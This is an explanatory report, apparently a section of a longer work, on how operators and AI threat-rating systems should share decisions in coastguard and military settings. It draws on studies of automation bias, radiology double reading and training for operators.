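A good message on the screen doesn't settle when the operator should see it, or who decides if she still disagrees. An organisation can settle both before the watch begins, with a procedure like this:

1. The operator records her own rating of the contact and how sure she is.
2. The software shows her the machine's rating and the evidence behind it.
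3. If the two ratings call for different responses, she finds out where the difference comes from.
4. She looks for new evidence, within a time limit.
5. If she and the machine still disagree, a written rule sets the response or names the person who decides.
6. The software logs both original ratings, the reason for the difference, the decision and, later, what the contact turned out to be.

In the coastguard example, where 5% of contacts are hostile, the operator and the machine disagree on 150 of every 1,000. The other 850 need only steps 1, 2 and 6.

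### Judging before seeing the machine's rating

Showing the operator the contact and the machine's rating together is simpler than step 1, but it risks anchoring, where the operator stays close to the first answer they see.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two arrangements with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. Eleven saw an AI's answers from the start. The other eight saw them only after recording their own, and could then revise. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its answers from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first.

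Seeing the AI's answers early helped radiologists when the AI was right and reduced their accuracy when it was wrong. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, those who saw the AI from the start were 96% accurate when it was right and 62% when it was wrong, compared with 94% and 66% for those who committed to an answer first. Across all findings, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 91% and 90% respectively, though the study was too small to detect a modest difference.

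The radiologists who committed to an answer first changed only about 5% of the answers on which they disagreed with the AI, even though the AI alone was 94% accurate and more often right than they were. Committing first seems to have reduced their reliance on good advice as well as bad.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accept advice. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. Some had to decide before a simulated AI made a suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. Participants accepted wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation, but they still accepted some.

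Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. An organisation that lets operators choose their preferred display may therefore end up with the one that reduces over-reliance least. People who enjoy mental effort benefited most from the designs, so the designs may be less useful to an operator who tends to avoid effort.

A trial with doctors gives some support to showing the machine's opinion first. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of the language model GPT-4. Doctors who saw its opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, but this difference could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient, however, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points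 higher. Both groups scored higher than doctors without the AI, who averaged 75%.

It is uncertain how much time committing first adds. Fogliato's two groups both averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. Everett's doctors took 631 seconds per case when the AI went first and 688 when the doctors went first, but the gap was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions. A coastguard operator could record "harmless, fairly sure" with two key presses, so the delay should be much shorter. Annoyance may be a bigger problem than delay, since Fogliato's radiologists found the AI less useful when they had to commit first.

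These results favour having the operator commit to a judgement first when she has evidence that the machine lacks, or when nobody knows how accurate the machine is in the present conditions. If the machine is clearly better and the operator has nothing to add, showing her its rating at once may lead to better decisions, but the organisation then learns very little from her agreement. The 87% chance that a vessel is hostile when both raise the alarm assumes that their judgements are independent, and an operator who has already seen the machine's alarm may only be repeating it.

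A busy crew could compromise by having operators judge first on every contact that might lead to force, and on a random sample of the rest. The sample would provide a record of what operators think without the machine.

### Keeping the machine's rating independent

The machine should produce its answer before it receives the operator's. Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the case and the answer were in the same text, and the transcripts suggested that the doctor's answer influenced the AI's analysis. An instruction doesn't reliably stop a language model from using text it has already been given, so it is safer for the software to compute and store the machine's rating before the operator enters hers.

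The display should also make clear that the rating comes from a machine. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which four radiologists reviewed mammograms (breast X-rays) already marked by either another radiologist or an AI. The researchers randomly chose whether to reveal the source. When the radiologists knew it, the rate at which they corrected the first reading rose from 13.6% to 19.1%.

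The radiologists also corrected wrong AI readings more readily than wrong human ones. They may have examined the AI's work more sceptically, but some of its mistakes were also easy to spot. It often marked large, harmless calcium deposits, and the radiologists rejected 63% of those marks. Extra scrutiny didn't make up for the AI's false alarms, and final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did.

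A reviewer can also make a correct answer wrong. Across all 1,760 double readings reported by Sossavi and colleagues, the reviewing radiologists corrected 213 of 446 wrong first readings and turned 68 of 1,314 correct ones into errors. The review was worthwhile here, but a more accurate first reader would leave fewer errors to correct and more correct readings to spoil.

### Looking for evidence before applying a rule

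A crew could skip steps 3 and 4 and apply the rule as soon as the ratings differ. This saves time, but a reviewer may then have to examine a dispute that one radio call could settle. If only the machine raises the alarm and the captain then names the local harbour pilot, as in the earlier example, the chance that the vessel is hostile would fall from 13% to about 1.5%, which is too low to justify even sending a boat to look.

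The search needs a time limit. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, an engineering method by Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), includes an invented example of an AI that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. A recommendation brings no benefit if the controller can't understand it in time. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may start to ignore the AI or follow its recommendations without understanding them.

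Recommendations that keep changing are a separate fault under the same method. An operator can't trace a disagreement if the rating moves from 85 to 60 and back while she reads. The display could freeze the disputed rating and mark any new evidence beside it, as long as an urgent change still triggers an alert.

### Five rules compared

If new evidence doesn't settle the disagreement, the written rule applies. The table below shows how five possible rules would perform on 1,000 contacts, 50 of them hostile. It uses the hit and false-alarm rates from the earlier example and assumes independent errors.

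| Rule | Threats found | False alarms | Contacts reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine decides | 45 | 95 | 0 |
| The operator decides | 35 | 48 | 0 |
| An alarm from either is enough | 48.5 | 138 | 0 |
| Both must raise the alarm | 31.5 | 5 | 0 |
| A reviewer settles disagreements | 45 | 11 | 150 |

In the last row, the reviewer is a third judge who finds 80% of threats and raises false alarms on 5% of harmless vessels. The operator and the machine both call 31.5 threats and about 5 harmless vessels hostile, and those ratings stand. They disagree about 17 threats and 133 harmless vessels. The reviewer correctly identifies 13.6 of those threats and wrongly flags 6.7 of those harmless vessels, bringing the totals to about 45 threats found and 11 false alarms.

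This arrangement finds as many threats as the machine does alone, with about an eighth of the false alarms. The reviewer doesn't have to be exceptional. If he rated all 1,000 contacts alone, he would find 40 threats and raise 48 false alarms. The arrangement works because a false alarm now requires two of the three judges to mistake a harmless vessel for a threat.

The right rule also depends on the response to an alarm. Suppose, as before, that sending a boat to a harmless vessel counts as 1 and missing a threat counts as 15. The total is then 282 if both the operator and the machine must raise the alarm, 170 if the machine decides, 160 if either alarm is enough, and 85 with a reviewer. The reviewer lowers the total by 75 compared with the next best rule. He has 150 reviews to do, so he is worth having if each review counts as less than half a wasted trip.

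In the earlier example, attacking a harmless vessel was four times as bad as failing to stop a hostile one. With errors weighted this way, the total is about 38 if the operator and the machine must both raise the alarm before the crew fires, and about 51 if a reviewer settles their disputes. When the reviewer sides with the alarm in a dispute, the vessel is hostile only 67% of the time, below the 80% needed for firing. A crew can therefore let a reviewer settle disputes about sending a boat but require the operator and the machine to agree before anyone shoots.

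### When the judges share mistakes

A reviewer who is called in only for disagreements never sees the mistakes that the operator and the machine both make. In the earlier example of shared errors, both raise the alarm on about 24 harmless vessels per 1,000 contacts instead of 5, and none of these go to review. Even with an independent reviewer, total false alarms rise from 11 to about 29.

The result is worse if the reviewer looks at the same radar picture and finds the same vessels confusing. If he wrongly flags 30% of the disputed harmless vessels instead of 5%, the total reaches 52, which is more than the operator would raise alone. A reviewer with a camera or a different radar is more useful than one who looks again at the operator's screen. He should also give his opinion before he hears theirs.

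Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, examined this arrangement mathematically and with real judgements. A person and a machine judge independently, and a second person breaks any tie. If each person is right with probability p and the machine with probability m, and their errors are independent, then

accuracy = pm + p²(1 − m) + p(1 − p)m

The terms cover the three ways to reach a correct answer: the first person and the machine are both right, only the first person is right and the second person sides with them, or only the machine is right and the second person sides with it.

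The result differs from the machine's answer only when both people reject it. Whether the tree beats the machine therefore depends on who is more likely to be right in that situation. It does so when

m / (1 − m) < (p / (1 − p))²

If people are right 80% of the time, their odds of being right are 4 to 1, and the threshold is 16 to 1. The tree would then be more accurate than any machine that is right less than about 94% of the time.

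Real people share too many mistakes for this to hold reliably. Berger and colleagues recombined existing human and machine judgements from six datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, world events and whether defendants would be arrested again. In all six, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people, and it needed 28 to 44% fewer human judgements. But it was less accurate than the machine alone in every dataset. In five of them, people's answers correlated more with each other's than with the machine's, so two people who outvoted the machine were often making the same mistake.

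The researchers counted every case once and did not weight the errors by the harm they would do. The second person also didn't know about the dispute. A real reviewer who knows may look harder, or may side with a colleague he has to keep working with.

The tree does have one practical advantage in that designers can adjust the machine's threshold. If the machine labels everything a threat, an alarm from either person is enough. If it labels everything harmless, both people must raise the alarm. Thresholds between these extremes let an organisation choose how many false alarms it will accept for each extra threat found, without retraining its staff.

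### Double reading in breast screening

Breast screening has the best-measured version of this procedure. In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), two trained readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, other readers or a panel make the final decision, a step called arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall.

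Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what happens when an AI replaces one of the two readers. They took past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres and excluded about 9%, mostly because the AI could not process them. Pairs of readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases much as they would in a clinic. Google made the AI, and several of the researchers work there.

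| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| False-alarm rate after arbitration | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Cases arbitrated at the centre that arbitrates disagreements only | 3.9% | 9.4% |
| Cases arbitrated at the centre that arbitrates every recall | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The hit rates look low because the researchers also counted cancers diagnosed up to 39 months after the mammogram. The AI arrangement was no worse than two people, within the five-percentage-point margin the researchers had set in advance.

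Replacing a reader saved time, but the extra arbitration used some of it up. Warren and colleagues report savings of 36% and 44% at the two centres, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as one reading. Their starting total appears to omit the time the centres already spent on arbitration. Including it gives a saving of about a third at each centre. An organisation that replaces an operator with a machine should likewise count the reviewers it will need.

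Arbitration also removed most of what the AI had added, because the arbitrators dismissed early signs of some cancers that the AI had flagged. Before arbitration, the human reader and the AI between them had flagged 32% of the cancers that appeared between screenings, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 6%.

The arbitrators had good reasons to doubt the AI. They overruled it on 2,400 women, of whom 93 had cancer or later developed it, so about 96% of these decisions were right. Of the 84 women with cancer whose tumour location researchers had recorded, the AI had failed to mark the right place in 36. But being right 96% of the time doesn't prove that the arbitrators used the best threshold. If missing one of these cancers is more than 25 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, and further tests would have found them all, recalling all 2,400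 would have been better.

The arbitrators also had earlier mammograms, which the AI does not analyse, for about half the cases sent to them in the AI arrangement. In 60% of those cases, readers said the earlier images had changed their decision. This supports looking for new information before taking a vote.

Simulations can miss how people will treat a machine's findings. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested the same version of the AI on 115,973 mammograms, and cancer detection rose by 17.7% when the AI replaced the second reader in a simulation. In Warren's study, where real people arbitrated, detection rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000 women, which could be chance. The two studies used different women, so arbitration may not explain the whole gap. But a navy that tests a decision rule only by simulation could also overestimate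 its benefit.

Warren's study used past cases, so no woman's treatment depended on the arbitrators' decisions. Prospective trials such as Britain's EDITH trial can show whether readers behave the same way when treatment depends on what they decide.

### What a crew cannot copy from a clinic

Recalling a woman for more tests after screening is like sending a patrol boat to look. A recall can cause anxiety and use up appointments, but the tests usually correct a mistaken one. Screening results are therefore weak evidence about which rule to use for firing a missile.

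A clinic can also wait for its arbitrators, and it eventually learns which women had cancer. A smuggler, unlike a tumour, might study the AI and change appearance in response. If a smuggler sent out a hundred decoys that fooled only the machine, the reviewer would have a hundred more cases to examine while the real boat slipped past.

Bad weather can overload the reviewer. In the earlier example, haze tripled the machine's false-alarm rate to 30%, which would raise disagreements from 150 to about 320 per 1,000 contacts. At two minutes each, the reviewer's work would grow from five hours to nearly eleven. A procedure that works on clear days could fail in haze, so planners should staff it for the worst conditions in which they expect to use it.

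### When there is no time for a reviewer

An organisation can work out in advance the latest moment a response would still succeed. If a missile would arrive in 60 seconds and the crew needs 20 to launch an interceptor, they have 40 seconds to decide. That is enough for a 30-second review but not a two-minute one, and the crew needs to know beforehand what to do when there is no time for the longer one.

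The best default is often an action that protects the crew without harming anyone, such as turning the ship, raising the alert or warning the contact. These steps can also produce evidence. If none is available, the written rule has to specify whether the crew should treat the contact as hostile.

Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 US Navy training manual that made this choice for aircraft that do not give the correct friend-or-foe reply. If time was short, the crew had to assume that the contact was an enemy. This protects the ship, but how often the assumption is wrong depends on the mix of friendly and hostile aircraft, so a default written for a lone ship in a major war could be disastrous over a crowded airfield. Suppose that 3% of friendly transponders fail and that hostile aircraft never reply. If friendly and hostile aircraft are equally common, 97% of the silent ones are hostile. If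 there are 100 friendly aircraft for each hostile one, three out of four silent aircraft are friendly.

### When silence counts as consent

When Patriot or AEGIS is set to fire unless a person stops it, an operator who says nothing has in effect agreed. But she may not have seen the warning, may be dealing with another aircraft, or may not realise which setting is active.

The coastguard figures show how much this choice can matter. Suppose the machine proposes action against every contact it rates a threat, and the operator answers 60% of these proposals in time. When she answers, she follows her own independent rating.

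| What happens if she does not answer | Threats acted against | Harmless contacts acted against |
|---|---|---|
| The action goes ahead | 37 | 41 |
| The action does not go ahead | 19 | 3 |

If she always answered in time, both arrangements would give the same result, 31.5 threats and about 5 harmless contacts. The default matters only when she does not, so it matters most when a crew is busy or confused.

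If the operator gives no answer about a slow vessel, nobody should fire. The case for firing without an answer is strongest when a missile is about to hit the ship, because waiting could kill the whole crew. Even then, an officer should have to turn that setting on deliberately, for a limited time and area, after checking what friendly and civilian aircraft are nearby. The system could also demand an answer early, while there is still time to stop the missile.

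### A veto that nobody uses

An operator who has a veto may not use it. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher as saying that a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff is in practice fully automatic. Comparing recorded first ratings with actual vetoes can show when this has happened.

In the coastguard example, the machine raises 140 alarms per 1,000 contacts, and the operator, judging on her own, would call 104 of those contacts harmless. If the log shows only two vetoes, she is giving up her own view nearly every time she disagrees with an alarm. She may be doing so because the machine gave her good new evidence, because she had no time, or because she thinks objecting will get her into trouble. Two vetoes would be no cause for concern if her first ratings had agreed with the machine on 138 of the 140.

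With only a log of final decisions, a reviewer can't tell these cases apart or detect the opposite problem. Matthews and colleagues report that in research on older automation, operators commonly dealt with conflict by neglecting the machine and relying on their own judgement. An organisation might see many confident decisions in its records without learning that the crew had stopped reading the ratings.

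The log should include the operator's first rating, the machine's rating, and how much time was left when the operator saw the machine's rating. It should also record who made the final decision and under which rule. To catch shared mistakes, investigators also need to take some contacts on which all the ratings agreed and establish whether those ratings were correct.

### Whether a machine may overrule the operator

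A machine could overrule an operator by blocking an action she has ordered, or by taking an action she has refused. Passenger aircraft show two approaches to blocking. According to Kahn and colleagues, Airbus builds in hard limits, which block commands that would damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. Boeing uses soft limits, which warn the pilot but let him override them. Both companies have good safety records.

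The case for a hard block on firing is that a person under stress can make a terrible mistake, and the machine may have correct information that she has missed. If the coastguard operator acted against every contact she rated a threat, she would act against 48 harmless vessels per 1,000 contacts. If the machine could block her, that number would fall to 5, but 3.5 more threats would get through.

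But these figures assume that the machine's accuracy holds. If smugglers learn to fool it and its hit rate drops from 90% to 30%, as in the earlier example, the block lets her stop only 10.5 threats instead of 35. An attacker who can imitate a friendly transponder could use the block as protection. The aviation comparison is also imperfect, because an aircraft's limits depend largely on physics and measurements such as speed, while a vessel's hostility is an inference about people who may be trying to hide it.

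Even physical measurements can fail. In 2009, ice on Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic. Critics argued that years of protection by automation had weakened pilots' ability to fly without it. An operator who expects the machine to block every bad order may likewise become less careful about giving them.

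The right to override a system is of little use to an operator who doesn't understand the system. Boeing added software called MCAS to its 737 Max to help keep the aircraft stable. Pilots could override it, but Boeing had not explained it well to them, and two crashes involving the software killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Soft limits, which operators can override, therefore need as much explanation as hard ones.

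People also resist taking orders from machines. Matthews and colleagues describe worries about whether a robot's authority is legitimate and about losing autonomy. They warn that forcing a person to accept a machine's judgement could turn a dispute about the task into hostility towards the machine. This warning is mostly inferred from research on human teams, and preventing a shootdown would matter more than avoiding such hostility. But a crew that resents the block may look for ways around it.

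Letting the machine attack over an operator's objection is much harder to defend. In the coastguard example, the machine would be right in only 13% of such disputes. A much more accurate machine could save lives when the operator wrongly refused, but it could still be wrong in a particular case, and an operator who has actively objected may have information the machine lacks.

A block can be useful if it delays an irreversible action instead of forbidding it. If the machine detects a valid friendly code or a steady climb along an airliner's route, it could hold the launch and show the reason, and a second officer with access to the raw data could lift the block. The organisation would have to test that the block can be lifted in the time available. When a missile is seconds away, the delay could be fatal, so the crew may need to switch the block off for that kind of target before the fight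 begins.

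## Training, monitoring and responsibility

A rule that gives the operator the final decision helps only if she notices when the machine is wrong. Organisations usually turn to training for this. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Experiments suggest that they can reduce it, but a course that reduces one kind of error may not reduce the other.

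### Telling people about the errors

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested three kinds of instruction on 144 students. This appears to be the experiment on one- and two-person crews mentioned earlier. The students flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid did not announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

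| What the crews learned beforehand | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's directives | 3.84 |
| They must check them | 3.31 |
| They must check them, and people tend to make omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

Skitka reports that the third group did better than both of the others. The averages support this only for the comparison with the first group. With about 32 crews in each group, a gap of less than about 1.1 errors could easily be due to chance, and the third group averaged only 0.72 fewer errors than the second. The experiment therefore can't show how much the teaching added to a plain order to check.

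Even the third group followed 43% of the wrong directives. No form of instruction changed the number of omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. This may be because an operator can check a directive but has no cue to look when the machine doesn't issue one. Adding the word "Verify" to each directive had no effect on either kind of error.

Jovchevski and colleagues favour a more demanding prompt, the Reflection Machine, which asks the operator questions such as why the system made this recommendation and what else could explain the data. They also recommend "defeaters", which display evidence against the machine's answer. They accept that operators could start clicking through either one as a formality, and that Reflection Machines are only suitable when there is some time to think. They argue that varied follow-up questions would be harder to ignore than a fixed reminder. That is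 plausible, but because "Verify" failed, an organisation should test such a prompt on its own crews before relying on it.

### Letting people see the machine fail

Experiencing an aid's failures can reduce omission errors. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and analysed the results of 23. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail. For half of them, it gave no alarm for two of the ten faults during training, and the researchers made sure that they found out.

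In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed that fault too, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail.

This training did not protect them against a different failure, a wrong diagnosis. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74% of the students acted on it, with almost no difference between the groups. By contrast, in an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but watched the system no more closely while the aid was silent.

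Crews seem to improve mainly on the failures they have practised, so Skitka's result doesn't mean that training always works better on commission errors. Bahner and colleagues recommend covering every function of the machine. Exercises with a machine that rates vessels should include a hostile vessel it labels harmless, a trawler it labels a threat and a vessel it never displays.

In the test, students without failure training also learned almost as much from one failure on the job as the other group had learned from the training. When the aid missed a second fault, 22% of them missed it too, compared with 18% of the trained group. An exercise can provide that first failure without endangering anyone.

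How long the lesson lasts is unknown, because the students took the test on the day they trained. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports an experiment with 88 students in which seeing an aid fail had a stronger effect than seeing it work. But an operator may see hundreds of correct ratings between failures, so the lesson could still wear off. An organisation could find out how fast by comparing crews who trained last week with crews who trained six months ago.

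### Looking without seeing

An order to check the data won't help an operator who opens the data without taking it in. In another experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 18 of about 40 students with an aid acted on its wrong diagnosis. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading needed to discover the error. Students who noticed the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent no more time than they had when the aid was right.

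Before operators open the display, trainers could have them state the reading they would expect if the machine were right. This would make a mismatch harder to overlook, although none of these experiments tried it.

The same experiment supports practising without the machine. Students who carried out repairs themselves got better at stabilising the system by hand. Those whose aid did the repairs did not improve at this, though their ability to diagnose faults did not suffer. That is mildly reassuring for threat assessment, which is closer to diagnosis, but a crew that may lose its machine in a fight should still rehearse rating contacts without it.

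Students in a simulator have little at stake and no long-held habits to overcome. The West Point cadets were better than civilians at resisting wrong advice, but Kahn and colleagues could not establish that the cadets' training was the cause. An organisation could find out whether training helps its own staff by choosing at random which crews train first and testing all crews before the rest start training.

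### Planting errors in exercises

An organisation can measure how much its crews rely on the machine in service by logging operators' first ratings, any changes to them and the outcomes. But an accurate machine makes few errors to learn from, so exercises can include deliberate ones. Similarly, airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and notifies the screener afterwards. Exercises should also include ratings that look odd but are right, or operators could get full marks by rejecting every machine rating.

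An operator who catches 12 of 40 errors could have a true catch rate from about 18% to 45% (the 95% interval). This range shrinks with the square root of the number of errors, so halving it takes about four times as many errors. With 48 catches out of 160, it would still run from about 23% to 38%.

Improvement in an operator's score is even harder to measure than the score itself. If she catches 12 of 40 planted errors before a training course and 18 of 40 after it, her score has risen from 30% to 45%, but the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of 36. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of 15 points, testers would need about 160 planted errors before the course and another 160 after it.

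An operator who has been through many planted errors is no longer typical of people who work with a dependable machine. In Bahner's test, most of the students without failure training missed the first unannounced fault and most caught the second, so an average of the two would not show how watchful they were before or after the first fault. Testers should report the result for the first planted error separately, because it is the closest to how an operator would perform on a normal watch.

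Planting a few errors for each of many operators is the better way to evaluate a training course. One error for each of 160 people gives more information than eight for each of 20, because the same person tends to respond in the same way. These pooled figures can't be used to grade an individual. A supervisor with 40 results for one operator can use them to choose which decisions to review with her, but shouldn't use them to rank her against a colleague.

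### When nobody learns the answer

Outside exercises, crews often never find out what a contact was. The gaps are not random, because people investigate the contacts that worried them.

The coastguard's machine flags 90% of hostile vessels and 10% of harmless ones. If 500 out of 10,000 vessels are hostile, the machine will flag 1,400, of which 450 are hostile. If the coastguard inspects only flagged vessels, its records will include those 450 hostile vessels but not the 50 that the machine missed, so the machine will appear to have a hit rate of 100%.

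The remedy is to inspect some unflagged vessels at random. If the coastguard inspects 860 of the 8,600, it should find about five hostile ones, which would suggest that the machine missed about 50 in all. An estimate based on five vessels is imprecise, however. The machine could plausibly have missed anywhere from 16 to 117, so its hit rate could be anywhere from 79% to 97%. Random inspections are expensive, but without them the coastguard cannot estimate how many threats get through.

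Some outcomes remain unknown. A smuggler may carry nothing on the day of the inspection, and a strike may destroy the evidence of what its target was. The log needs a separate entry for "unknown". If staff record these contacts as harmless, every undetected smuggler will count as a success for whoever called the vessel harmless.

### After every software update

An update can make a machine more accurate but make the team using it less accurate. Suppose the old version makes ten errors in a set of recordings, eight on fishing boats and two on ferries. The crew knows the machine is weak on fishing boats and catches six of those errors, but it never questions the machine's output on ferries, so four errors get through. The new version makes only six errors, but they are all on ferries, so the crew misses all of them.

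The organisation should therefore run the new version on old recordings, list the contacts whose ratings changed, and show the crew examples before it enters service. It then needs to test the crew and the machine together, because testing the machine's accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem with the ferries. A short test can't prove much, because a version that makes no mistakes on 100 known contacts could still have an error rate of about 3%.

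In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars because the controls on its Autosteer function might not prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla responded with a software update that added more alerts and checks. Kahn and colleagues report in their 2024 brief that the update came without training or certification and that drivers could skip the written summary. In April 2024 US regulators opened an investigation that covered the update. Unlike a carmaker, a navy can keep a new software version out of service until its operators have trained on it.

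### Why the crew's own opinion is not enough

Asking operators how well they work with the machine would be easier, but their answers can mislead. In another of Skitka's experiments, 80 students did the flying task with or without the automated aid. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, and students without it missed 0.18. Yet the two groups gave similar ratings for the task's difficulty and their own effort.

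Students who believed more strongly that the aid made them accurate also tended to make more errors of both kinds. Their belief had some basis, since students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An aid can improve an operator's total score while also causing mistakes that the total doesn't show.

A questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the problem either. The students relied on the aid too much even though they underrated it. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%.

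Daniela Fernandes and colleagues found a similar gap among chatbot users in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026). In their study, 246 people used a chatbot to answer 20 logic questions from a law-school admission test. They scored about three points higher than an earlier comparison group but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their performance less accurately. Operators' opinions are still useful for finding a confusing display or an impossible workload, but a supervisor needs recorded decisions to know how often operators catch errors.

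### Negligence and misplaced trust

When an operator follows a wrong rating and someone dies, an inquiry has to decide how much she is to blame. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that her blame depends on how she treated evidence that the machine was wrong.

Weak automation bias, in which an operator never checks the machine's assessment against other evidence, resembles negligence. She intended no harm, but her job required her to look. The comparison applies only to evidence that someone with her expertise could have found and understood with reasonable effort.

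Jovchevski and colleagues regard strong automation bias, in which an operator knows of the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway, as an unwarranted transfer of trust. Their main argument starts from the premise that a person is kept in life-and-death decisions to weigh the facts of the case and answer for the result. An operator who says "the evidence pointed the other way, but the system is usually right" has given a reason for trusting the system, but not for attacking this target. They think this is worse than openly handing the decision to a machine, because the person who was supposed to exercise judgement did not.

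They also argue that strong bias undermines the operator's autonomy. In their example, a radiologist believes that a lump in a patient's lung needs further tests, but acts against that belief and sends the patient home because the software called the lump benign. They concede that this argument is weaker when the radiologist doubts his own judgement and sincerely believes the software is better.

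A good record is evidence about the case at hand. In the coastguard example, when the operator sees a threat and the machine does not, the machine is right 92% of the time. If she knows this and has no unusual evidence, she should lower her estimate of how likely a threat is, even though she has reasons for suspicion. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system greatly outperforms people at something they can't verify. To show bias, an inquiry therefore has to establish both that she knew of contrary evidence and that she gave the machine more weight than its record justified.

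One of the studies they cite shows how hard that is. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias. But even a sensible policy for deferring to the AI will sometimes make an estimate worse, and a split of 38 to 29 could easily arise by chance if switching helped as often as it hurt.

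A trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) is better evidence, because participants received identical advice under different labels. Among those who thought another player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated with that player without advice, and 44% did when an AI advised them to. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. Unless the participants had a reason to think the AI knew more than the expert, the AI label alone led some of them to act against their own assessment.

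The division into weak and strong bias also leaves out the 11 students who opened the right readings but did not take them in. They consulted the evidence, so their failure was not weak bias as defined, but they may never have known that the readings contradicted the machine. In a log of mouse clicks, they would look like people who knew the truth and ignored it, so an inquiry should not infer what an operator understood from what she opened.

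### What designers and commanders control

A common reply is that operators work under conditions that other people chose. Jovchevski and colleagues accept much of this. They leave out evidence that was beyond the operator's reach, and they distinguish automation bias from deference under institutional pressure. In a survey they cite, many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment software could predict behaviour, but preferred to use it because it reduced the professional risk of their decisions.

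But they also argue that organisations create excessive trust, for example by demanding a long justification from anyone who overrules the machine. If so, an operator's employer is partly responsible for her misplaced trust, and bias is harder to distinguish from pressure than their definitions suggest.

The Patriot and AEGIS systems are good evidence for the reply. The Army made Patriot automatic by default, while the Navy had several qualified sailors use AEGIS to identify each aircraft. In the British Post Office case, Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who blamed "the gross failure of management" rather than the technology. The life-support experiment also supports the reply, because one change to the training sharply cut the share of students who missed the first silent fault.

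Even under similar conditions, some people do the job more carefully than others. In the same experiment, students had the same machine and similar workloads, but those who caught the wrong diagnosis had been checking 89% of the relevant readings all along, while those who acted on it had been checking 49%. An operator who had the time, the training and the evidence can fairly share the blame for not looking.

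An inquiry could start from these distinctions:

| What the inquiry finds | Who is mainly responsible |
|---|---|
| She could not have reached the contrary evidence in time | Designers, or whoever set the workload |
| She had the time and training to check, and did not look | The operator |
| She opened the evidence but did not take it in | Designers and trainers, if other crews do the same |
| She understood it, but nobody had told her how often the machine was wrong in such cases | Commanders |
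| She understood it and feared punishment for overruling the machine | Commanders |

To find out whether the conditions were at fault for an operator's mistake, investigators can replay the recording of the incident to other trained operators who do not know how it ended. If most of them make the same mistake, replacing the original operator won't prevent it from happening again.

### Laws and policies

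The duties that mention automation bias most directly are mostly voluntary. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* calls on endorsing states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. States should also keep its use within a responsible human chain of command. According to Kahn and colleagues, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024.

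AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in an AI policy database, dates the declaration's current version to 9 November 2023 and misleadingly says it "requires" states to act. The US State Department called the contents "non-legally binding guidelines" when it presented the first version in February 2023, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI*. The declaration does repeat that military AI must comply with international humanitarian law, whose obligations bind states whether or not they endorse the declaration.

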